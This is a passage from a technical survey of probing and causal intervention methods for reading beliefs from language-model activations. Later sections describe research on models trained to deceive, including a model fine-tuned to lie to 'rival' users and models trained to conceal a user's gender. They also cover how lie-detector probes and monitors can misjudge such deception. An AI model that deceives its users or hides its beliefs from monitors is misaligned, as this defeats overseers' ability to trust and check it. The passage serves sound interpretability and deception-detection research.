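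The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the model, such as preferring "are", perhaps because "children" is the nearest noun. The activation may encode the subject as plural, or it may correctly encode it as singular and a later layer may mishandle it. The researcher shifts the activation until the probes classify the subject as singular, again leaving other properties alone. If "is" becomes more likely, the activation had misrepresented the subject. If nothing changes, the mistake probably arose elsewhere. Harding includes this criterion because people often explain a model's errors by what it represents.

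Both interventions use probes as stand-ins for the later layers because nobody knows how those layers extract number. The later layers might extract the information in a form that a given probe misses, so Harding wants the change to register on every plausible probe. No experiment can check every probe or hold every other property constant, so Harding offers the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

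A simpler method, which needs no probe, is to copy in the activation from "The men with the children" and check whether "are" becomes more likely. This works well for sentences that differ in only one respect. But it assumes that the model represented the second sentence correctly, so it is a poor way to find misrepresentations.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Ablation by projection removes whatever an activation has along one direction:

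1. Take the probe's weights as the direction and divide them by their length, which gives a direction *u* of length 1.
2. Run the model up to the chosen layer and compute *a* · *u*, which measures how far the activation extends along *u*.
3. Subtract that amount of *u* from the activation, using the formula below.
4. Run the remaining layers on the result and compare the answer with the original one.

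$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

The city probe had weights 1 and −1, so *u* is about (0.71, −0.71). For "Paris is in France", at (3, 1), *a* · *u* is about 1.41, and multiplying that by *u* gives (1, −1). Subtracting this from *a* leaves (2, 2). "Paris is in Japan", at (1, 3), also becomes (2, 2), so no decoder can tell the two sentences apart. If the later layers add the two numbers, the total is still 4 and the answers stay the same. If they subtract the second number from the first, the difference becomes 0 and the model has no basis for choosing between YES and NO.

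In a real model, a new probe trained on the altered activations can often decode the label along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection keeps removing directions and training new probes until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label, though a non-linear probe may still do so.

Steering adds a direction instead. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* gives the standard formula, in which *v* is the direction and α sets the size of the push:

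$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

Researchers often compute *v* as a difference of means. The two true city sentences average (3.5, 1.5) and the two false ones average (1.5, 3.5), so *v* is (2, −2). Adding *v* to the activation of "Paris is in Japan" gives (3, 1), the activation of "Paris is in France", so a model that subtracts will now answer YES. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit verbalisers' descriptions, they also end up adding a vector to the activation.

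### Amnesic probing

Ravichander and colleagues had already found that models encode linguistic properties they do not need for their task when Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, gave an early and clear demonstration that a probe's accuracy on a property does not reliably indicate how much the model uses it. They used repeated projection to remove six properties, one at a time, from the last layer of the language model BERT, then had BERT predict each word from the altered activation. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of words correctly.

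| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
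| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows matter most. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance at all. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage caused by removing it, but six properties are too few to provide strong evidence.

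The first row shows why the random control is necessary. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones. Another control tests whether the removal also took out other information. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels and retrained its output step. This fully restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech, but for dependency accuracy reached only 74%, so that removal had taken out other information too.

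The result for phrases holds only for one layer and one task. In the experiment above, BERT's input included each word it had to predict. When the words were hidden, removing phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, both slightly more than random removal did. Removing phrase boundaries in the middle layers lowered accuracy on hidden words the most. BERT may therefore have finished using these boundaries before the last layer, where they could still be decoded.

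A model can also rebuild information that a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers in the visible-word setting, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. If removing information from an early layer doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may have recovered that information from what was left.

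### Truth probes and instructed lies

A direction can affect a model's answers even when the parts of it with the most weight in the probe do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. Bürger's general truth direction, *t*_G, still separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

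They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would alter the answer margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would have produced two or three.

Removing 16 to 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But the probe's output changed about five times as much when the probe-only features were removed as when the shared ones were.

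The paper's title overstates the result. Ranking features by direction alone ignores how active they are, and a feature that closely matches the probe contributes little if it is almost never active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The study is good evidence against judging what a model uses from a probe's weights, but not evidence that this probe's direction was irrelevant to the model.

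### Decoded beliefs and choices

If a model acts on its beliefs, decoded beliefs should help explain its choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a maze described in text. Before the model began to reason, probes decoded without error whether it held the key and whether the door was open, in positions the probes had not been trained on. They also decoded the model's location to within one cell 95.5% of the time.

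The researchers also estimated how much the model valued each position, by fitting a formula to its past moves. The belief–action gap is then the value it gave up by not choosing the best move according to its decoded beliefs:

$$R = \max_{m'} \mathbb{E}[V(m')] - \mathbb{E}[V(m)]$$

Here *m* is the move the model made, *m*′ ranges over all four moves, and 𝔼[*V*] is the expected value of a move given the decoded beliefs. If going left has an expected value of 0.8 and the model goes right, which has an expected value of 0.2, the gap is 0.6.

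Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes became less accurate at locating the model. This suggests that reasoning brought the model's moves more in line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But the fitted values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so much of the initial gap may come from a poor estimate of what the model valued.

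Okcu and colleagues then intervened on the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning. A decoder could predict from these activations how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Yet steering towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. By contrast, changing the text to include a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct switched its choice in at least 90% of cases, except when the model was almost certain, when it switched in 62.5%.

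Okcu and colleagues say the failed steering does not show that the model doesn't use the decoded information. The steering also targeted a different property from the one decoded, since it was meant to change what the model had decided, while the decoder predicted how decided the model was.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* shows that a model can use decoded information even when that information does not correlate with its behavior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds and revealed the user's choice after each. They compared two versions of a Gemma 2 model, one trained on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly and the other on the flights the user really preferred. The model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program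 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other model. The beliefs about the user's preferences that probes decoded from it were also closer to the program's.

Across individual cases, however, more accurate decoded beliefs were not associated with choice probabilities closer to the program's (*p* > 0.5). Tsvilodub and colleagues warn against concluding that the beliefs didn't matter. For example, a model can hold the right belief and still choose badly when three flights suit the user almost equally well.

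The researchers therefore injected beliefs directly. For each preference, such as one for cheap flights, they averaged activations from 500 strong examples and mixed the average equally with the model's own activations, across 33 tokens and eight layers. The Bayes-trained model then made the recommendation that fitted the injected belief 77% of the time, compared with 52%, close to chance, for the other model. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The Bayes-trained model did use the beliefs, at least in part, although the correlation had not shown this.

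The injections worked best in the middle layers and not at all in the last ones, where probes could still decode the belief. As with BERT's phrase boundaries, the model may already have used the information before those last layers.

### When an intervention misleads

A push can produce an activation that no text would produce. Adding (2, −2) to the activation for "Paris is in Japan" gave an ordinary activation, but adding it to the one for "Paris is in France" gives (5, −1), and none of the four city sentences has a negative second number. If a later unit responds only when the second number is negative, the push could change the answer through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary processing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such mechanisms hidden pathways.

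To guard against effects caused by general disruption, researchers can use the smallest push that works and compare its size with the ordinary variation between texts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) made this comparison for interventions on the confidence that Gemma 3 expresses in its answers. Changes at one token had a very different effect from changes at the next, although both moved the activations about equally far from normal. The paper concludes that general disruption can't explain the results. This is a little too strong, because later layers may make little use of the second token, so even a disruptive change there would have little effect. Changing an unrelated property at the same token would be a better control. Researchers can also follow a curve fitted to real activations instead of a straight line, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural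 Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does, so that every step stays within the normal range.

Even a push of normal size may work only because it disturbs the model. The usual control is a random direction of the same length or, for an ablation, the same number of random directions. Without this control, Okcu and colleagues' 3.6% would have looked like a small success. But a random direction is often a weak control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter, so ablating it removes very little of the activation. A stricter control uses directions for other decodable properties and matches the amount of activation removed. Tiwari and colleagues' results pass a version of this test, because ablating the 16 features closest to the probe removed more than twice as much of the activation as ablating the shared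 features, yet changed fewer answers.

The hardest problem is telling whether a constant push to the activations changes an answer through the decoded content or only biases the model towards that answer. Suppose a push along a "truth direction" makes a model answer YES to "Is Paris in Japan?" The direction may encode truth or a tendency to say YES. Asking "Is it false that Paris is in Japan?" separates the two, because a push towards truth should now produce NO, while a push towards YES should still produce YES. This works only if the push is applied where the model reads "Paris is in Japan" and not where it answers.

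| Question | Answer before the push | After it, if the direction encodes truth | After it, if it encodes a tendency to say YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in Japan? | NO | YES | YES |
| Is it false that Paris is in Japan? | YES | NO | YES |

Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features in a test on 800 statements, which changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The imbalance arises partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rates still differ, since 12% of the "True" answers changed and 4% of the "False" ones did. They regard the consistent direction as a sign that the features cause the answers, but a simple push towards "False" would produce the same pattern.

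The accuracy figures fit that second explanation better. When instructed to lie, the model answered correctly 40% of the time before the ablation and 33% after it. If half the statements were true, answers unrelated to truth would be correct 50% of the time, so losing its information about truth should have raised the model's accuracy towards 50%.

An ablation can act as a push because projection sets the amount along a direction to zero, and zero may be far from normal. If true sentences usually have 7 along the direction and false ones 5, projection removes the difference of 2 but also shifts every activation by about 6. Replacing the amount with its average, *ā* · *u*, removes only the difference:

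$$a' = a - \big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot u\big)\,u$$

For steering, the equivalent precaution is to vary the push from case to case and to score both the cases where the answer should change and those where it should stay the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues weighted both kinds equally, so a push that always produced the same recommendation could not have scored well.

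## Knowledge a model does not express, and failures to find any

A probe may separate right answers from wrong ones on questions the model gets wrong, which suggests that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. If a decoder finds nothing, the model may lack the knowledge.

The claim that models know more than they express has several versions. A model might leave a fact out of one reply but state it when asked. It might never state the fact, however often anyone asks, but give it a high probability when judging a proposed answer. Or the fact might have no effect on any of the model's output probabilities. Researchers need activations to find the fact only in this last case.

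### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the claim measurable. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, give each answer a score, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

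An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score uses its activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external score.

The experiments used three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each question had 1,000 sampled answers, plus the correct one if it was missing from the sample. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked to judge the answer. The probe had the highest *K* for every model and type of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (14% higher for Llama and 57% higher for Gemma).

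One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
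| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above the other four, but all its scores are below 0.5, so the usual cut-off would reject all six candidates. *K* measures only the ranking. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, so a probe that favoured such answers would do equally well here.

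The most surprising cases are the 7.2% of questions for which none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. In these cases the correct answer was the only candidate that came from a database instead of the model, and the probe might have responded to that. One could test this by including the correct answer to a different question among the candidates as a decoy.

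The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but any study can try only a few. The probe had also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no training. An earlier study suggests that such labels matter. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes on two older models were more accurate than the models' own answers. But when they used labelled questions to fine-tune one of the models, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of three datasets. Most disagreements between the probe and the model arose where one of them had low confidence, and few arose where both had high confidence.

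Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question, such as those where the model's answers were split between a right one and a wrong one. On tasks the probes had not been trained on, however, they rarely beat a baseline that used only output scores.

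### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of the accuracy gap between probes and a model's answers requires access to activations. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit, such as inserting "not" or swapping two names, had made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

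A linear probe on the same model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure missing from the probe's training data. A baseline that measured word overlap between premises and conclusion reached only 0.759.

The knowledge that seemed hidden was at least partly present in the model's answer scores. Villuri and colleagues also examined the answer margin, which here is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. Without a probe or any training, the margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The model answered YES to everything because every margin was above zero.

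As with the badly placed cut-off in the first section, a good ranking can go with an accuracy of 50%. Some invented margins show how moving the threshold helps:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a threshold of 0 | Answer with a threshold of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 7 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 6 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 5 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3 | YES (wrong) | NO |
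| Invalid | 2 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the same margins, accuracy is 50% at a threshold of 0 and 83% at a threshold of 3.5.

In the real model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers chose a new threshold using 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 82% and lowered the average margin to almost exactly zero. The AUC hardly changed, so the examples mostly moved the margins and taught the model little about logic.

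The gap between probe and margin was smaller in larger models:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's own answers were worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of the largest model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

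The small model already answered YES almost every time before it was trained to please people, so that training did not introduce the tendency.

The probe's 0.964 also overstates how much logic the small model had done. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still pick out the valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the edited conclusions were implausible by themselves. The evidence is better for edits that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, where the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

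A shifted threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. It could explain the results of many studies that compare a probe's AUC with the accuracy of a model's answers. Those studies should also report the AUC of the answer margin.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

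Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than guessing:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to activations |
| Absent | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | nothing that only reads out the model's verdict |

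By this scheme, the small model was mostly miscalibrated, but a little of its knowledge was concealed. Information can also reach the output with the wrong sign. When the researchers asked for "A" or "B" instead of YES or NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but attached them to the wrong letters, an error that no threshold can correct.

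To check that the method doesn't find a verdict everywhere, they built a task that a decoder can't solve from the candidate answer alone. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every wrong answer is the right answer for another path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong answers contain the same positions. As intended, a probe given only the candidate answer had an AUC of 0.500.

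The small model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and the researchers classify the verdict as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The success on short paths shows that the method can detect this kind of verdict, which makes the near-failure on long paths more informative. The abstract's term, "undetected", is better than "absent", because a linear probe could miss a verdict that the model represents in another way.

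### Clues in the visible answer

Most studies of hidden knowledge let models write their answers freely, as Orgad and colleagues did, and then train a probe to predict which answers are correct. With this method, an answer's wording can reveal whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, they compared probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

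With correctness labels based on keywords, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 on new logical structures and the probe had 0.856. When two language models judged correctness more carefully, the baseline beat the probe by 12 to 13 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. The tested models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone could spot from the text alone. The share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% with keywords to 5.5% with the stricter judges, so many of the keyword labels had reflected wording more than correctness.

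This doesn't refute the results on trivia, where a wrong answer such as "BMW" looks as complete as a right one. But studies of free writing need a text-only baseline. Restricting the model to a one-word answer, as in the logic task, removes the clues in the wording.

### Knowledge that depends on the question

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. They read its activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation would lead the model to output.

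They first compared risky requests with harmless versions that differed in a few words. In 79 of 124 pairs, the model complied with both versions or refused both out of caution, so its behaviour didn't show whether it had registered the risk. The lens readings differed reliably between risky and harmless versions in two of twelve categories. This is weak evidence of hidden understanding, because the readings may only reflect the difference in wording.

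The second experiment presented 25 falsehoods in five ways. When a question presupposed the falsehood, as in asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model's answer accepted it in 18 of 25 cases. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong in only one to four cases, depending on the wording. The model therefore had most of these facts and could state them. A person might also answer the question about London's population without correcting the premise, so the model's failure to correct it need not mean concealment.

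In 25 of the 29 errors across all five wordings, the true word was among the lens's ten highest-scoring words in the later layers. "Paris" could score highly only because the prompt mentions France, so it would help to know how often related wrong words such as "Lyon" score as highly. An intervention gives better evidence. Removing the direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made three others worse, while removing a random direction restored it in none.

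### Establishing a belief before testing for lies

A lie detector can seem less accurate than it is if the supposed lies it is tested on are not lies. On the usual definition in this research, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a false statement can have other causes. A model that developers train to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be responding to the name, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. In either case, a detector that reports no lie is right, but the test counts that report as an error.

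Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They also trained 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning did show such a belief, and tested whether some of these models acted on it in other tasks. For example, they trained one model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, then asked it to translate sentences into French, where "I was very pleased" has a feminine form. Across such tests, the models built on the newer of two base models acted on the gender they had been trained to believe 78% of the time.

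This evidence is partly circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection. It also favours some detectors over others. A judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.)

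The other detectors' performance fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, again partly because of their thresholds. One activation probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 but an AUC of 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place.

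### Why a failed decoder does not show ignorance

A probe may score no better than guessing on activations from a model that has the information because the researcher chose the wrong layer or word position. In a test from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Gemma 2 had to work out a fact by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes did no better than guessing through layer 16 but separated the cases perfectly in later layers. When the prompt stated the fact outright, probes could decode it by layer 4. In one of Orgad and colleagues' tests, a probe for whether the answer was correct had an AUC of 0.71 at the last word of the reply and 0.85 at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital.

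The information may also be in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose a model represents a sentence as true when two numbers in its activation have the same sign:

| Activation | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true |
| (−1, −1) | true |
| (1, −1) | false |
| (−1, 1) | false |

No straight line separates the true points from the false ones. The difference-of-means method fails completely, because both groups average (0, 0). A more flexible probe could learn the distinction, because multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every true sentence and −1 for every false one.

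Real examples are harder to establish. Liu and colleagues found that combining a probe with the model's own answers was more accurate than using either alone in four of six tests, and concluded that the model must encode some information non-linearly. But the probe used activations from the question and answer together, while the model's answer depended only on the question, so combining them might have improved accuracy even if the model encoded all the information linearly.

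Unsuitable training examples are a third cause of failure. If a probe is trained on questions the model can't answer, the labels mark a distinction that the activations may not contain. Gekhman and colleagues describe a subtler risk in training a probe on a model's own right and wrong answers. Most of the right answers come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to detect familiar questions and fail to choose between two answers to the same question. To avoid this, they took both a right and a wrong answer from questions the model had answered correctly, although they didn't test whether the usual method would have failed.

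### Truth probes trained only on honest answers

A probe's training examples can weaken it, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how they can also make a model that has learned to deceive seem to no longer represent the truth.

In the main experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting a particular letter. After reinforcement learning, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave the false answer in every rival trial tested.

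A probe trained to decode the secret value from ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

The labels explain how this can happen:

| User | Secret value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

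In the ally trials, the secret value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained on these trials could learn either one, and no test on further ally trials could show which. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival trials the two are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one, it ranks them wrongly for the other. The two AUCs therefore add up to 1:

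$$\text{AUC}_{\text{secret value}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$$

The probe's AUC was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the answer the model should give. An AUC near zero means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in the wrong order. If the activations had contained no information about the truth, the AUC would have been near 0.5.

The secret value was still decodable, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mixing the two kinds of trial, because the probe trained on both had about 700 examples instead of 350. The prompt also states the value, so the probe may be decoding a copy of the prompt and not something the model worked out. Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversal. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value, probes trained on ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

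Retraining a probe for each condition can create a similar illusion. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe trained on a different wording and left unchanged had an AUC of 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on ally trials, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem. Anyone using only the new probe could have concluded that the wording had hidden the truth.

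The remedy is to include examples in which the true answer differs from the required one. But developers who want to monitor a model for deception may have no confirmed examples of it deceiving, and lies it was prompted to tell are an imperfect substitute.

### Positive controls

A failure to decode becomes informative when the same method succeeds in a case where the model is known to have the information. Researchers can create such a case by stating a fact in a prompt or training it into a copy of the model, then confirming from the model's behaviour that it has the fact. They then run the same kind of decoder with the same layers, word positions and number of training examples.

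How much a failure means depends on how often the method finds planted facts. Let *p* be the probability beforehand that the model has the information, *r* the share of planted facts that the method finds, and *f* the share of cases in which it reports a fact that isn't there. After a failure, the probability that the model has the information is:

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose *p* is 50% and *f* is 5%. If the method finds 95% of planted facts, a failure lowers the probability to 5%. If it finds 20% of them, a failure lowers the probability only to about 46%.

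This calculation assumes that the planted facts are as hard to find as the one in question, but the evidence suggests that they are often easier. One probe from Cooney and colleagues read a model's activations as the model answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep the user's gender secret, but a median of 0.65 across the models with trained secrets. A control that used only prompted secrets would therefore have overstated the probe's reliability. A fact stated in the prompt would also be a poor control for one that the model has to infer, since the two could be decoded from Gemma's activations at very different depths.

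The control also has to use the method that failed. Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the true word in 116 cases where Minerva had answered correctly, and the word disappeared from 99 of the answers. Removing a random direction had this effect in only three, so removing a word's direction works as intended. They also trained a probe to detect false premises, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 suppressed answers. They concluded that the probe's direction plays no causal role, but the check on word directions doesn't validate that experiment. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, at 77%, but they removed its direction in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was about 61%. The model may already have used the information before layer 19.

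## What more is needed for belief or knowledge

Even if a probe decodes truth rather than a closely related property, and the model uses what the probe decodes, the model may not believe a sentence that the probe marks as true. If a user asks the model to suppose that Paris is in Japan and plan a trip there, the model may represent "Paris is in Japan" much as it represents sentences it takes to be true, and its plan will depend on that representation. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes because they are different attitudes one can take to the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system that represents a war may believe the war has happened or have it as a goal.

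### The four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein chose their criteria so that a belief-like representation would do in the model roughly what beliefs do in a person, and so that people could measure it and learn something from it.

Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly correct on questions where the model should have the answer, because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, without assuming the same about monetary policy. Researchers can test accuracy on settled facts, using a penalty that rewards honest probabilities, such as the logarithmic penalty used to train probes. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a developer could train a model on falsehoods that it would then reasonably believe.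 They preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain success.

Coherence requires the decoded values to roughly obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoding method should also work on sentences joined by words like "and". Without coherence, it would be unclear what the model believes. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing whether the sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

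Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. This requirement is mainly practical, because researchers could use a uniform method to find a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. The natural test is to train a probe on some subjects and try it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently in each subject could still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth.

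Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief, because beliefs guide action. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper instead. This is harder to test than Harding's grammatical cases, because the change to expect depends on the model's aims, and a model can use accurate beliefs either to inform people or to deceive them.

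A representation can meet any one of the criteria and fail another:

| Case | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A probe that is right about plain sentences but wrong when they contain "not" | accuracy, on plain sentences | coherence |
| A probe that reports what is true in a consistent work of fiction | coherence | accuracy |
| A direction that separates true from false on every subject, but which later layers ignore | uniformity | use |
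| One direction for cities and another for numbers, each of which guides the answers | use | uniformity |

### A coherence check with probabilities

For any two sentences *A* and *B*, the laws of probability require that:

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

$$P(A) + P(B) - 1 \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\big(P(A), P(B)\big)$$

The upper limit is the rule about conjunctions that the city probe broke in the first section. The lower limit holds because the conjunction is false only if *A* or *B* is false. If each has a 12% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 24%.

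Suppose a probe gives these invented values:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.88 |
| Paris is not in France | 0.20 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | 0.88 |
| Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Japan | 0.95 |

The first two add up to 1.08, which is 0.08 too much. The conjunction should lie between 0.76 and 0.88, but it is 0.07 above that range.

The first error may be trivial, because lowering the probe's constant by about 0.3 changes the first two values to 0.84 and 0.16, which add up to 1. But the same constant applies to every sentence, so this won't work if other pairs add up to less than 1. Neither rescaling nor changing the constant can correct the conjunction. Researchers should therefore calibrate a probe first and then count the violations that remain.

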